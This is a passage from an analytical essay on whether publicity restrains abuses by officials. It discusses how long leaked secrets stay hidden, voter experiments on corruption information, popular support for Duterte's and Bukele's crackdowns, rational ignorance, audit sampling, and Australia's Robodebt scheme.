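In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) doubts that leaders choose to let damaging leaks go unpunished, and thinks the government is mostly unable to stop them. He points out that experienced observers can often spot a planted leak by asking whom it helps, so sparing true leakers does little to disguise the planted ones. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, leakers would go to foreign publishers. When the Justice Department seized Associated Press phone records after a 2012 story about a bomb plot, newspaper publishers accused the department of violating the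 constitution.

Pozen's theory works best for senior officials and Sagar's for junior ones, who have little to offer the White House. Neither theory should reassure anyone who relies on leaks to expose abuse. Pozen reports that senior officials leak more, usually to advance a policy, while those who leak to expose wrongdoing are mostly career staff. A president has the least reason to protect these staff.

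### How long a secret lasts

Leaks raise the chance that misconduct comes to light, which is the probability r in the inequality for the five-step argument. A simple formula shows how much the number of insiders matters. Suppose each insider has the same probability p of leaking in any one year, and that each decides independently. One insider keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. All n insiders keep it for t years with probability

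(1 − p)^(nt)

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a physicist's attempt to test conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing, estimated p from three exposed secrets. His lowest value, from the NSA surveillance that Snowden exposed, is about 4 in a million per person per year. He assumed that 30,000 people knew, that the secret lasted six years, and that it had an even chance of coming out by then. His highest value, from a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, is about 245 in a million. The formula then gives these chances that a secret survives ten years:

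| Number of insiders | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 66% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 2% | practically zero |

Grimes used a slightly different formula, which gives nearly the same answers when leaks are rare. It fails for very large groups because it caps the average rate of exposure at one a year, so a secret known to a million people would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

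*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different error five weeks after the paper appeared. Grimes's equations for secrets whose insiders gradually die had allowed the probability that the secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible because a leak cannot be undone. The correction did not change p or the results for groups of constant size. Grimes (2021) used the same low estimate of p in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

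The main problem with the estimate is that Grimes based it only on secrets that came out. Suppose there are 100 secret programmes, each with 1,000 insiders, and five leak after five years while the other 95 stay hidden for ten. There are then 5 leaks in 975,000 person-years, so p, the chance that an insider leaks in a given year, is about 5 in a million. A researcher who knows only about the exposed programmes would count 5 leaks in 25,000 person-years and estimate p at 200 in a million, about forty times too high.

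Grimes admits that his method may overstate p, but he thinks his high counts of insiders more than offset this. The 30,000 people in the NSA case were the agency's whole staff, and far fewer probably knew about the programme. If only 1,000 did, his method would give a p thirty times higher. The two errors have opposite effects on p, and there is no way to tell which is larger. The Tuskegee study, his third case, was hardly a secret, since its doctors had published reports on it in medical journals since the 1930s, though few people outside medicine read them.

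Insiders also differ, and they are more likely to leak what shocks them. If 20,000 immigration staff had all known the rule on entering homes, it would have had about a 95% chance of staying secret for eight months under Grimes's low estimate, yet it came out. One case proves little, but an unlawful-looking order to thousands of officers is probably much harder to hide than that estimate implies.

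Although p is very uncertain, a leak clearly becomes more likely as n grows, so an official who wants to hide an abuse should tell as few people as possible. Leaks are therefore a better check on large secret programmes than on one officer who beats a prisoner in front of a loyal partner. An agency that replaced its officers with machines would have fewer people who could leak.

### What the Pentagon Papers and Snowden changed

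In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, gave the *New York Times* most of a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions on the Vietnam War. It showed that successive governments had misled the public. He held back four volumes on diplomacy because he thought publishing them could do serious harm. The government went to court to stop newspapers from printing the rest, and the Supreme Court ruled that it had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a ban.

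The ruling protected newspapers but not Ellsberg. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he went free in 1973 only because the judge dismissed the case over government misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. *Outlawing Leaks* describes the result as an equilibrium in which the government could try to prevent leaks but could not prevent the publication of leaked material, and it says recent developments have undermined this balance. WikiLeaks is an obvious example, since it lets leakers reach a worldwide audience without a newspaper. In 2024 its founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence secrets, so the legal distinction between leakers and publishers is less secure than it was.

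Snowden's leak changed the law on surveillance more directly. Courts could now examine the secret interpretation of Section 215, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In 2020 another federal appeals court held that the programme had broken the law. Delmas noted that intelligence contractors had no whistleblower protection when Snowden leaked. In 2018 Congress forbade reprisals against contractors who report wrongdoing to approved recipients such as inspectors general, but the law does not cover those who, like Snowden, go to the press.

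The Snowden case was a much weaker deterrent. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's leaks showed that it did, and many people condemned the programme, but Clapper stayed in office until 2017. Snowden, the only person who faced prison, was charged under the Espionage Act within weeks of the leaks and has lived in Russia ever since.

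### Leakers and whistleblowers in 2025 and 2026

Governments had already become more willing to prosecute. The American Constitution Society (2017) warned that the first Trump administration was promising to pursue press leaks aggressively, after a record number of cases under Obama. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and laptops while investigating a contractor accused of mishandling classified documents. Such a search can frighten people who have leaked nothing classified, because a reporter's phone can identify her other sources.

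Internal whistleblowers lost protection in the same period. In February 2025 President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. Dellinger dropped his case after an appeals court let the dismissal stand while the case continued. For about six months that year, the board that hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers, had too few members to decide cases.

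All this probably lowers p, and by the formula, halving p doubles the time a secret can be expected to last. But it also changes where the remaining leakers go. An official who distrusts the internal channels has more reason to try a journalist, and one who fears that the FBI will search the journalist's phone has more reason to try a foreign publisher or an anonymous website. Before printing a story, an American newspaper will often ask officials which details could get somebody killed, which an anonymous website may not do.

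## Publics that approve of the abuse

Anyone who leaks a file to expose an abuse expects readers to be angry. But even if a newspaper prints the whole file and everybody reads it, the official may escape punishment for one of four reasons:

| What people make of the disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| They don't believe it | A mayor's supporters think the audit report is an opposition trick |
| They believe it and don't care | Voters assumed all along that mayors steal |
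| They approve | Neighbours are glad that the police shot a suspected drug dealer |
| They disapprove but can't act | The dealer's family has no lawyer and nobody to vote for |

Disbelief, indifference and approval all lower j, the probability that people who understand what an official did will condemn it. Powerlessness lowers s, the probability that their condemnation brings a penalty. The official keeps his job in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Better evidence may persuade people who doubt the report, but it will not change the minds of people who approve of the abuse.

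### What voters do with an audit report

The best evidence is about corrupt mayors, because researchers can use votes to measure the public's response. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how mayors had spent federal money in municipalities chosen by lottery. It put summaries of the findings online and gave them to the media. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared 205 municipalities whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with 168 whose audits came out afterwards. All had first-term mayors who could run for re-election.

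On average, mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the effect depended on what the auditors found. An audit that found two corrupt violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, from roughly 40%, and one that found three cut it by almost 14. Ferraz and Finan infer that voters already expected some theft and punished only mayors who stole more than usual.

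Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In towns with one station, two violations lowered a mayor's chances of reelection by 11 points, while a clean report with local radio raised them by 17. Bentham would have liked this result, since publicity helped honest officials and hurt corrupt ones. But the lottery did not determine which towns had radio stations, and only 27% of them did. Ferraz and Finan also had no direct proof that voters had heard of the reports.

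Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points in towns without local media. Where there were local media or public prosecutors, mayors who could stand again behaved much like those who could not, which may be because mayors in their last term still fear exposure or prosecution.

The Brazilian result encouraged charities and aid donors to tell voters about their politicians. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports coordinated trials of this approach in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The researchers agreed in advance how to analyse the trials and promised to publish whatever they found. Six of seven planned trials went ahead, with 24,007 observations. Within two months of an election, researchers gave randomly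 chosen voters facts about the incumbent, such as irregular spending or poor attendance in parliament, by flyer, text message or video.

Voters who learned that a politician had done worse than they thought were 0.36 percentage points more likely to vote for him. The plausible range ran from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 3.5, so the true effect may have been zero. The trials could reliably detect only a change of about 5 percentage points. A smaller effect could matter in a close election, but it would deter few politicians.

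The voters' beliefs about a politician had almost no relation to how he had performed. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Yet the information did not, on average, change their opinion of politicians' honesty or effort. Some voters had trouble understanding it. Whether they trusted its source made no clear difference, which is some evidence that disbelief does not explain why their opinions stayed the same.

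The flyers and messages also reached people privately, whereas a Brazilian who heard about an audit on the radio knew that his neighbours had heard it too. Bentham's merchants needed that kind of knowledge before they could refuse to pay. But in the three trials that also informed people in public, bad news about incumbents still had no clear effect. Good news helped them, mostly because of a large effect in one trial.

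### Voters who stay at home

Some voters in Mexico responded to evidence of corruption by giving up. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in 2,360 voting precincts in 12 municipalities before the 2009 local elections. In 150 precincts, flyers told households what share of a public-works fund their mayor had spent corruptly. In another 300, the flyers gave harmless facts about the same fund. Mexican mayors could not run for re-election, so voters could punish only the mayor's party.

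Compared with the harmless flyers, the corruption flyers cut turnout by 1.3 points, from 52% of registered voters. The mayor's party lost 0.43 points and its challengers lost 0.86. When the flyers reported that more than two thirds of the money had been spent corruptly, turnout fell by 7 points, the mayor's party lost 2.6 and the challengers lost 4.5.

A corrupt party can increase its share of the vote this way. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 registered voters vote, 230 for the mayor's party and 290 for its challengers. After the worst flyers, the mayor's party gets 204 votes and the challengers get 245. The party's share of the votes cast rises from 44% to 45%, although it loses 26 votes.

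These voters may have believed the flyers and disapproved, but seen nobody better to vote for. Chong and colleagues found some support for this, since challengers lost more where their candidates came from the local congress, which Mexicans particularly distrust. But the result for the worst cases rests on only two municipalities, and flyers reporting moderate corruption had hardly any effect.

EGAP, the research network behind the coordinated trials, describes another experiment in Mexico, conducted before the 2015 municipal elections. Audit reports did not reduce the incumbent's vote where voters already believed he was sufficiently corrupt. Such a politician has little reputation left to lose, like the tax inspector in a service that everybody thinks is corrupt.

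Combining many such experiments, *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) puts the average penalty for corrupt candidates at zero percentage points in field experiments and about 32 in surveys with imaginary candidates. Part of the gap may come from field experiments that used weak flyers nobody read. But survey respondents also like to give the respectable answer, and condemning an imaginary candidate has no consequences for them.

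### Partisans who know better

An official's supporters may agree that he did wrong and still vote for him. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked 1,691 Americans to choose repeatedly between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal details. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor should prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct, or ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

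Candidates who took the undemocratic position lost 11.7 points of the vote on average. When Graham and Svolik looked only at pairs of candidates like those in real elections, where party and policy usually go together, the loss was 3.5 points. Only 13.1% of respondents would desert their own party's candidate over it if that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side. Most respondents had correctly identified these practices as undemocratic in an earlier survey, so on this evidence the five-step argument fails at the punishment step rather than the judgement step.

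A small model explains why. Place voters and candidates on a policy scale from 0 to 10. A voter dislikes a candidate by the square of the distance between them, and dislikes an undemocratic one by a further amount d. If policy has weight a and the candidates stand at x₁ and x₂, with x₁ the higher, an undemocratic candidate 1 loses the voters who lie just on his side of the midpoint, over a stretch of length

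d / (2a(x₁ − x₂))

Suppose that a is 1, d is 2 and voters are spread evenly. If the candidates stand at 6 and 4, the stretch is 0.5 long and he loses 5% of the electorate. If they stand at 8 and 2, it is 0.17 long and he loses 1.7%. Voters care equally about democracy in both races, but punishing him in the second means accepting a much worse opponent.

A candidate who loses 3.5 points to a single opponent sees the margin shift by 7, which is enough to defeat someone who expected to win by 5 points but not someone who expected to win by 20. Publicity may therefore restrain politicians in close races but do little in safe seats, where Graham and Svolik also think officials are largely insulated.

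Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special congressional election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many Montanans had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted on election day. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. Gianforte won, later pleaded guilty to assault, and became governor in 2021.

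Later research has broadly supported the experiment's findings but complicated the explanation. Svolik and others ran similar experiments in seven European countries and found that respondents on the illiberal right were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates. The political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) surveyed the United States and 22 other democracies and found that people tend to see an undemocratic act as democratic when it serves policies they like. If he is right, some partisans don't condemn the act because they don't see it as undemocratic. In the Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Larry Bartels discusses research linking many Republicans' acceptance of anti-democratic moves to ethnic antagonism rather than to support for Donald Trump.

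### Killings and mass detention that voters liked

Voters who forgive a corrupt mayor rarely want him to steal, but some voters do want the police to be brutal.

Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. The police eventually counted more than 6,000 deaths in their anti-drug operations, and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court estimated that between 12,000 and 30,000 people had died by March 2019. Photographers followed the police at night, and newspapers printed pictures of the bodies.

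In a December 2016 poll by Social Weather Stations, a Philippine polling institute, 85% of respondents were satisfied with Duterte's war on drugs. In the same poll, 94% thought it important that the police capture suspects alive, and 78% worried that they or someone they knew might be a victim of an unlawful killing. Satisfaction was still 82% in mid-2019. Most Filipinos apparently supported a war on drugs but disliked how the police were fighting it, and this dislike did not stop them from supporting Duterte.

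One killing in Rodrigo Duterte's anti-drug campaign reduced his support for a while. In August 2017 police shot Kian delos Santos, 17, and claimed that he had fired at them. Security camera footage showed officers dragging him away. Duterte's net satisfaction rating, the share satisfied minus the share dissatisfied, fell from 66 in June to 48 in September. He took the police off the campaign in October and put them back in December, by which time his rating had recovered to 58. In 2018 a court convicted three officers of the murder.

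El Salvador went further in making its methods public. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, its legislature declared a state of emergency at the request of President Nayib Bukele. The emergency suspended people's right to learn why the police were arresting them and let the police hold them for 15 days, instead of three, before they saw a judge. The legislature has extended it monthly, and by early 2026 the police had detained more than 90,000 people, about 1.4% of the population. Bukele admitted in 2024 that 8,000 detainees had been innocent and said the government had released them. The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted more than 400 deaths in custody by the end of 2025.

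Bukele's government published videos of shaven-headed prisoners, stripped to their shorts and bent double, in a new prison for 40,000. In a 2022 poll by IUDOP, the opinion institute of the Central American University in San Salvador, about three quarters of respondents supported the state of emergency. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote and turnout a little over half. In 2025 a poll by the newspaper *La Prensa Gráfica* still put his approval at about 85%.

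The fall in the murder rate explains much of this approval. El Salvador had over 100 murders per 100,000 people in 2015 and officially about 2 in 2024. The rate had already fallen to about 18 in the year before the emergency, so mass detention did not cause the whole decline, but people who no longer pay a gang to keep their shop open may not care. Even if each detainee had ten close relatives, and no two detainees shared any, about 84% of Salvadorans would have no close relative in prison.

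Publicity can then encourage the abuse. Suppose that people who hear of an officer's unlawful search applaud it with probability k, and that their applause is worth B to him. The officer refrains if

r · c · (j · s · L − k · B) > G

The officer refrains from a search when rc(jsL − kB) is greater than G, where r is the probability that the search comes to light, c the probability that people understand it, L the penalty and G his gain from the search itself. Let c be 0.5, j 0.2, s 0.4 and L 10,000, so that the threat of condemnation, jsL, is worth 800 to him. Let k be 0.6 and B 3,000, so that the applause, kB, is worth 1,800. Suppose he would rather not search because of the trouble and paperwork, which makes G minus 400. If r is 0.6, the expression equals minus 300 and he does not search. If the force publishes every search, r rises to 1, the expression falls to minus 500 and he searches.

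### Do frightened people tell pollsters the truth?

A respondent who has just told an interviewer that the police might kill her has a reason to say she likes the president, whether or not she does. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many public figures on a list they support, but not which ones. The first group's list has, say, four names, and the second group's has the same four plus the president. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.1, about half of the second group supports the president, and no respondent has had to reveal an individual opinion.

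The political scientists Yuko Kasuya and Hirofumi Miwa ran a list experiment in the Philippines in early 2021. In *Pretending to Support?* (2023) they estimated that open answers overstated approval of Duterte by about 39 points. List experiments are imprecise, because people miscount and guess, but an overstatement that large would put Duterte's real support far below his published ratings.

Secret ballots suggest that much of Duterte's support was real. In May 2025, voters in Davao, his home city, elected him mayor by a landslide while he was detained in The Hague.

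In El Salvador, about 58% of respondents to an IUDOP poll published in June 2025 thought that people who criticised the government were likely to suffer for it. They had good reason, since police had arrested Ruth López, an anti-corruption lawyer at the human rights group Cristosal, in May. Cristosal moved its staff out of the country in July, and later that month the legislature abolished limits on presidential re-election. Nobody can say how many of those who tell pollsters they approve actually disapprove but can't act, and the government's conduct makes it harder to find out.

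### Tocqueville and Mill on the majority

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, asked in *Democracy in America* (1835) where a person wronged by the majority could turn. He argued that public opinion is the majority's opinion, the legislature represents the majority and obeys it, the executive owes its office to the majority, the police are "the majority under arms", and a jury is the majority sitting in judgement.

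Tocqueville described a Baltimore newspaper that opposed the War of 1812, which was popular in the city. A mob broke its presses and attacked its editors. The militia ignored the call to help. The magistrates put the editors in prison for their safety, but the mob broke in, killed one man and left others for dead. A jury acquitted the rioters, although everybody in Baltimore knew what had happened.

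In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill pointed out that the people who exercise power are not always the people over whom it is exercised, and that a majority may want to oppress a minority. He also thought that society can punish people without officials, and that its disapproval is harder to escape than the law because it reaches further into the details of their lives. Mill favoured open voting, but he did not think public opinion was always right, and in *On Liberty* he argued that it should not control conduct that harms nobody else.

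This is a serious objection to Bentham's tribunal, because he worried about a privileged few who profit from misrule. In El Salvador most people profit from it, or believe they do, and the detainees are a minority.

### Other judges

Courts can protect people whom the public dislikes. In 1989, when about seven in ten Americans wanted a constitutional amendment against burning the flag, the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had burned one in Texas. The court could do this because its judges held office for life and the majority could not easily change the constitution. The proposed amendment failed in the Senate.

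When Bukele's party took control of the legislature in May 2021, it dismissed the five judges of the constitutional court on its first day. Their replacements ruled that Bukele could run again, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. Judges can also share the public's fear. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in the case of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave.

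An advantage of Bentham's worldwide tribunal is that foreigners may judge more coolly. Police in Manila arrested Duterte on an ICC warrant on 11 March 2025 and flew him to The Hague, where prosecutors set out their case at a hearing in February 2026. But the foreign judges could act only because Duterte had quarrelled with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., whose government handed him over. Duterte had also anticipated the danger, announcing the Philippines' withdrawal from the court in 2018, soon after its prosecutor began examining the killings.

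Foreign governments have their own interests. In March 2025 the United States began paying El Salvador to imprison Venezuelans it had deported. In its annual human rights report that August, the State Department said there were no credible reports of significant abuses in El Salvador, though it had listed many in its report a year earlier.

A later generation may condemn what an earlier one approved. In a poll of March 1942, 93% of Americans supported removing Japanese immigrants from the west coast, and 59% supported removing American citizens of Japanese descent. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded each survivor 20,000 dollars. By then Franklin Roosevelt, who signed the removal order, and John DeWitt, the general who carried it out, had been dead for decades. The later condemnation was worth having, but it could have restrained officials in 1942 only if they cared how people would judge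 them 46 years later.

### The duty to give an excuse

Mill and Elster both suggest that people behave better when they have to justify themselves, even to a public that judges badly. The Philippine police are a hard test of this claim. Duterte said openly that he would be happy to slaughter drug addicts, but his officers still repeatedly reported that the people they killed had fought back.

Having to claim self-defence did not keep many suspects alive. In 2020 the United Nations human rights office reported on a sample of police operations in Manila. Officers claimed to have recovered guns from the people they killed, but guns with the same serial numbers had turned up beside different bodies in different places. Police seem to have started carrying spare guns to leave beside bodies so that they could claim self-defence.

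It also gave investigators something to check. If the law had let officers kill anyone they suspected, they would have had no reason to write down a serial number.

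## Officials who act too often to watch

The investigators who noticed the same gun serial numbers beside different bodies had the time to compare police reports and were employed to do it, unlike most citizens. A tax authority or a welfare agency may make millions of decisions a year. Even if it publishes them all, and even if the public would condemn an abuse, the five-step argument fails when nobody reads enough of them to find it.

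### What reading is worth to one citizen

The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that it is rational for most voters to know little about government, because one voter can do so little. In his view, it is rational to do something only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and money it takes, and even free information takes time to absorb. A voter mainly uses political information to choose between parties, but her vote almost never decides a large election, so she gets the same government whether she chooses well or badly. Most people therefore do best to learn only what they pick up anyway, from conversation or the car radio, which economists call rational ignorance.

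Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million voters and a corrupt customs service, and that an honest service would be worth $500 to each voter. A voter needs three hours with the service's annual report and its auditors' comments to judge it properly, and she values her time at $20 an hour. The election will decide whether anyone reforms the service, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election.

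| | She alone reads | All million voters read |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to her | $60 | $60 |
| Expected gain to her | a twentieth of a cent | $500 |

Everyone would be better off if everyone read, but each voter does better still by leaving the reading to the others.

The calculation changes if the voter cares equally about everyone else. A one-in-a-million chance of winning $500 for each of a million people is worth $500, which would seem to justify reading the report if reading it were certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one. If there is only a 5% chance of that, the gain falls to $25, and she should spend the evening helping her neighbours in some other way. She also has other agencies to watch, and at three hours each, 200 agencies would take her fifteen working weeks.

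The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected in Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013) that voters don't reason this way. He cited a finding that 70% of American voters think their individual votes "really matter", so those voters can't be ignoring politics because they have concluded that their votes are useless. He is probably right about how voters think, but even a voter who never calculates the odds can notice that reading a customs report takes an evening and changes nothing she can see. The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Telling people how much they are missing might help if they don't realise it, but it won't give them a reason to spend the evening reading.

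Downs allowed that some people have good reason to be well informed, since they may enjoy it, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or lobby. Bentham's *Political Tactics* describes the first group, readers who followed politics for amusement. Lobbyists have the strongest motive. An importer who saves $2 million from a lenient customs ruling will read everything the customs service publishes, so the most attentive readers of an agency's records will often be people who profit from its favours.

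### Patrols and alarms

Legislators are in a similar position, since no committee can read a million files. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for complaints from people who think an agency has wronged them. McCubbins and Schwartz used the distinction to argue that a Congress that seldom patrols may still control its agencies.

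Politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out that a legislator on patrol may spend weeks finding a problem that no voter cares about, whereas a complaint comes from a constituent who will be grateful when the legislator fixes the problem. He thinks American procedural law helps people sound the alarm in time, because agencies generally have to announce proposed rules, hear objections and keep a record. But he notes that politicians lose little when a large, scattered group stays silent, because such a group seldom becomes an electoral force. A system of alarms can therefore suit legislators while failing the people whom officials are harming.

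For an alarm to work against an abusive official, four things have to go right:

1. The person harmed knows about the harm. Someone whose calls an agency secretly records does not.
2. She connects it to something an official did wrong. A taxpayer whom an inspector picked for his politics may get the same letter as one picked at random.
3. She can complain at a cost she can bear. Few people will spend two days at a tribunal to recover $40.
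4. Somebody with power over the official responds.

Whoever responds to a complaint also has to decide whether to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, observe that anyone who reports to a legislature has an opportunity to lie, so the legislature has to consider who has a motive to. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, lists what can make a report credible: the person making it gave something up to do so, would suffer for lying, or is known to want what the legislature wants. A welfare claimant who complains once in her life is easier to disbelieve than an industry association that expects to be back next year, because the association has a reputation to protect and she does not. Making complaints expensive would make the remaining ones more credible, but it would also silence people with small losses or no money.

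### The citizen who scans

In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, the American sociologist Michael Schudson (1998) says he thinks we expect the wrong thing of citizens. He traces the ideal of the well-informed voter to American reforms of about 1880 to 1910, and offers California's 1996 voter guide as an example of that ideal taken to absurdity. He proposes instead a "monitorial" citizen, who scans the news without studying it and acts when something looks wrong. He compares this citizen to parents at a swimming pool, who look idle but are keeping an eye on the children and will jump in if they have to.

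Scanning the news is a good answer to Downs, because it takes almost no effort and still lets citizens react to a scandal. Schudson adds that a warning can be brief and still be useful, as Paul Revere's "The redcoats are coming!" was.

Schudson compares citizens to parents watching their children at a pool, but parents can see the whole pool, while citizens see only what someone has already reported. Thousands of small wrongs, each in a private letter, attract little attention. Schudson insists that democracy needs experts and institutions between citizens and government. Citizens can rely on scanning the news only if someone else is reading more closely.

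### What random checks catch

An audit office can read a random sample. Suppose it reviews each official act with probability f, chooses the acts independently, and always recognises an abuse when it reviews one. An official who commits k abuses then escapes detection with probability

(1 − f)^k

| Abuses committed | 1% of acts reviewed | 5% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
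| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically zero | practically zero |

Random checks are therefore very good at catching repeated misconduct. If a clerk takes a small bribe from 300 people a year, an office that reviews a random 1% of his cases has a 95% chance of catching him. But an officer who beats one prisoner has a 99% chance of escaping the same review. If the beating is worth 1,000 to him, in the units of the five-step inequality, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 for this review alone to deter him.

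Alarms and patrols can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A prisoner with broken ribs has a strong reason to complain. Someone who lost two shillings has less reason, but a patrol that checks a sample of cases can still find the loss. The worst gap is in catching rare, grave wrongs to people who cannot complain because they are dead, have been sent abroad or never learned what happened.

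Auditors can narrow that gap by reviewing serious cases at a higher rate than routine ones. Suppose a police force makes 100,000 stops a year, 100 people are injured in its custody, and the audit office can review 1,000 cases. A simple random sample would include about one of the injuries. If the office instead reviews all 100 injuries and uses its other 900 reviews on randomly chosen stops, an officer who makes 300 unlawful stops has about a 7% chance that none of them is reviewed, compared with 5% under the simple random sample. The office should get its list of injuries from hospitals, since an officer who has beaten a prisoner may not report the injury.

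The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises an abuse. If she recognises it only with probability q, the chance of escape becomes (1 − fq)^k. An auditor who checks whether staff followed the manual will find nothing wrong when the manual itself is unlawful. In that case q is zero, and a larger sample doesn't help.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to testing fire-alarm oversight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an unlawful method to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

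Unemployment benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The welfare department compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain, sometimes years later. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her old payslips, the system could divide her annual income by 26, assume she had earned that amount every fortnight, and recalculate her benefit.

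In a simplified example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. She had no income while she was claiming, so she owes nothing. But the system averages her $26,000 over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight and would cut her benefit by $450. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, the system calculates a debt of $5,850.

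Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the government collected more than A$750 million.

People knew about the harm because the department had written to demand money, but many could not tell that the demand was wrong, since few people remember what they earned in a particular fortnight five years ago. There was also no official to blame for any one calculation. Complaining was hard too. By official figures, about 55 million calls to the welfare agency got a busy signal in the 2016–17 financial year, though this includes repeated attempts and calls on every subject.

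Enough people complained anyway. Volunteers set up a website called #NotMyDebt to collect their accounts, and newspapers reported them. On 10 January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry because of the volume of complaints (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023). Up to this point, complaints had triggered oversight as intended.

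The response failed. Officials left out of their reply to the Ombudsman legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on the method. His office's draft report still raised questions about legality, but InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the final version omitted them. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, later said he should have referred the question to a tribunal. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, concluded that his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Supporters of the scheme could now tell critics that the Ombudsman had looked into it.

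People also appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where in March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year. But the tribunal heard these first-tier cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to a higher tier, which published its decisions, but chose not to. The official who ran the department's internal reviews never read Carney's key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment.

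The Guardian reported in 2020 that the tribunal had ruled against such debts 76 times before the scheme ended. That is about one ruling for every 5,000 people affected, and each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The department could lose roughly A$4,000 in a private hearing and keep using a method that had raised more than A$1 billion. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with nothing to decide.

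A later claimant, Deanna Amato, had more success. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and announced that it would stop raising debts by averaging alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

The error in Robodebt was a division by 26, so finding it required neither a large sample nor access to the computer code. Anyone who understood the law could examine one such debt and see that all the others had the same fault. Carney did that in March 2017. If the tribunal had published his ruling, everyone who received a debt letter could have quoted it.

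The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July of that year that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the preface quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). She thought that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks had done nothing to hinder the scheme. Mothers told her inquiry about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

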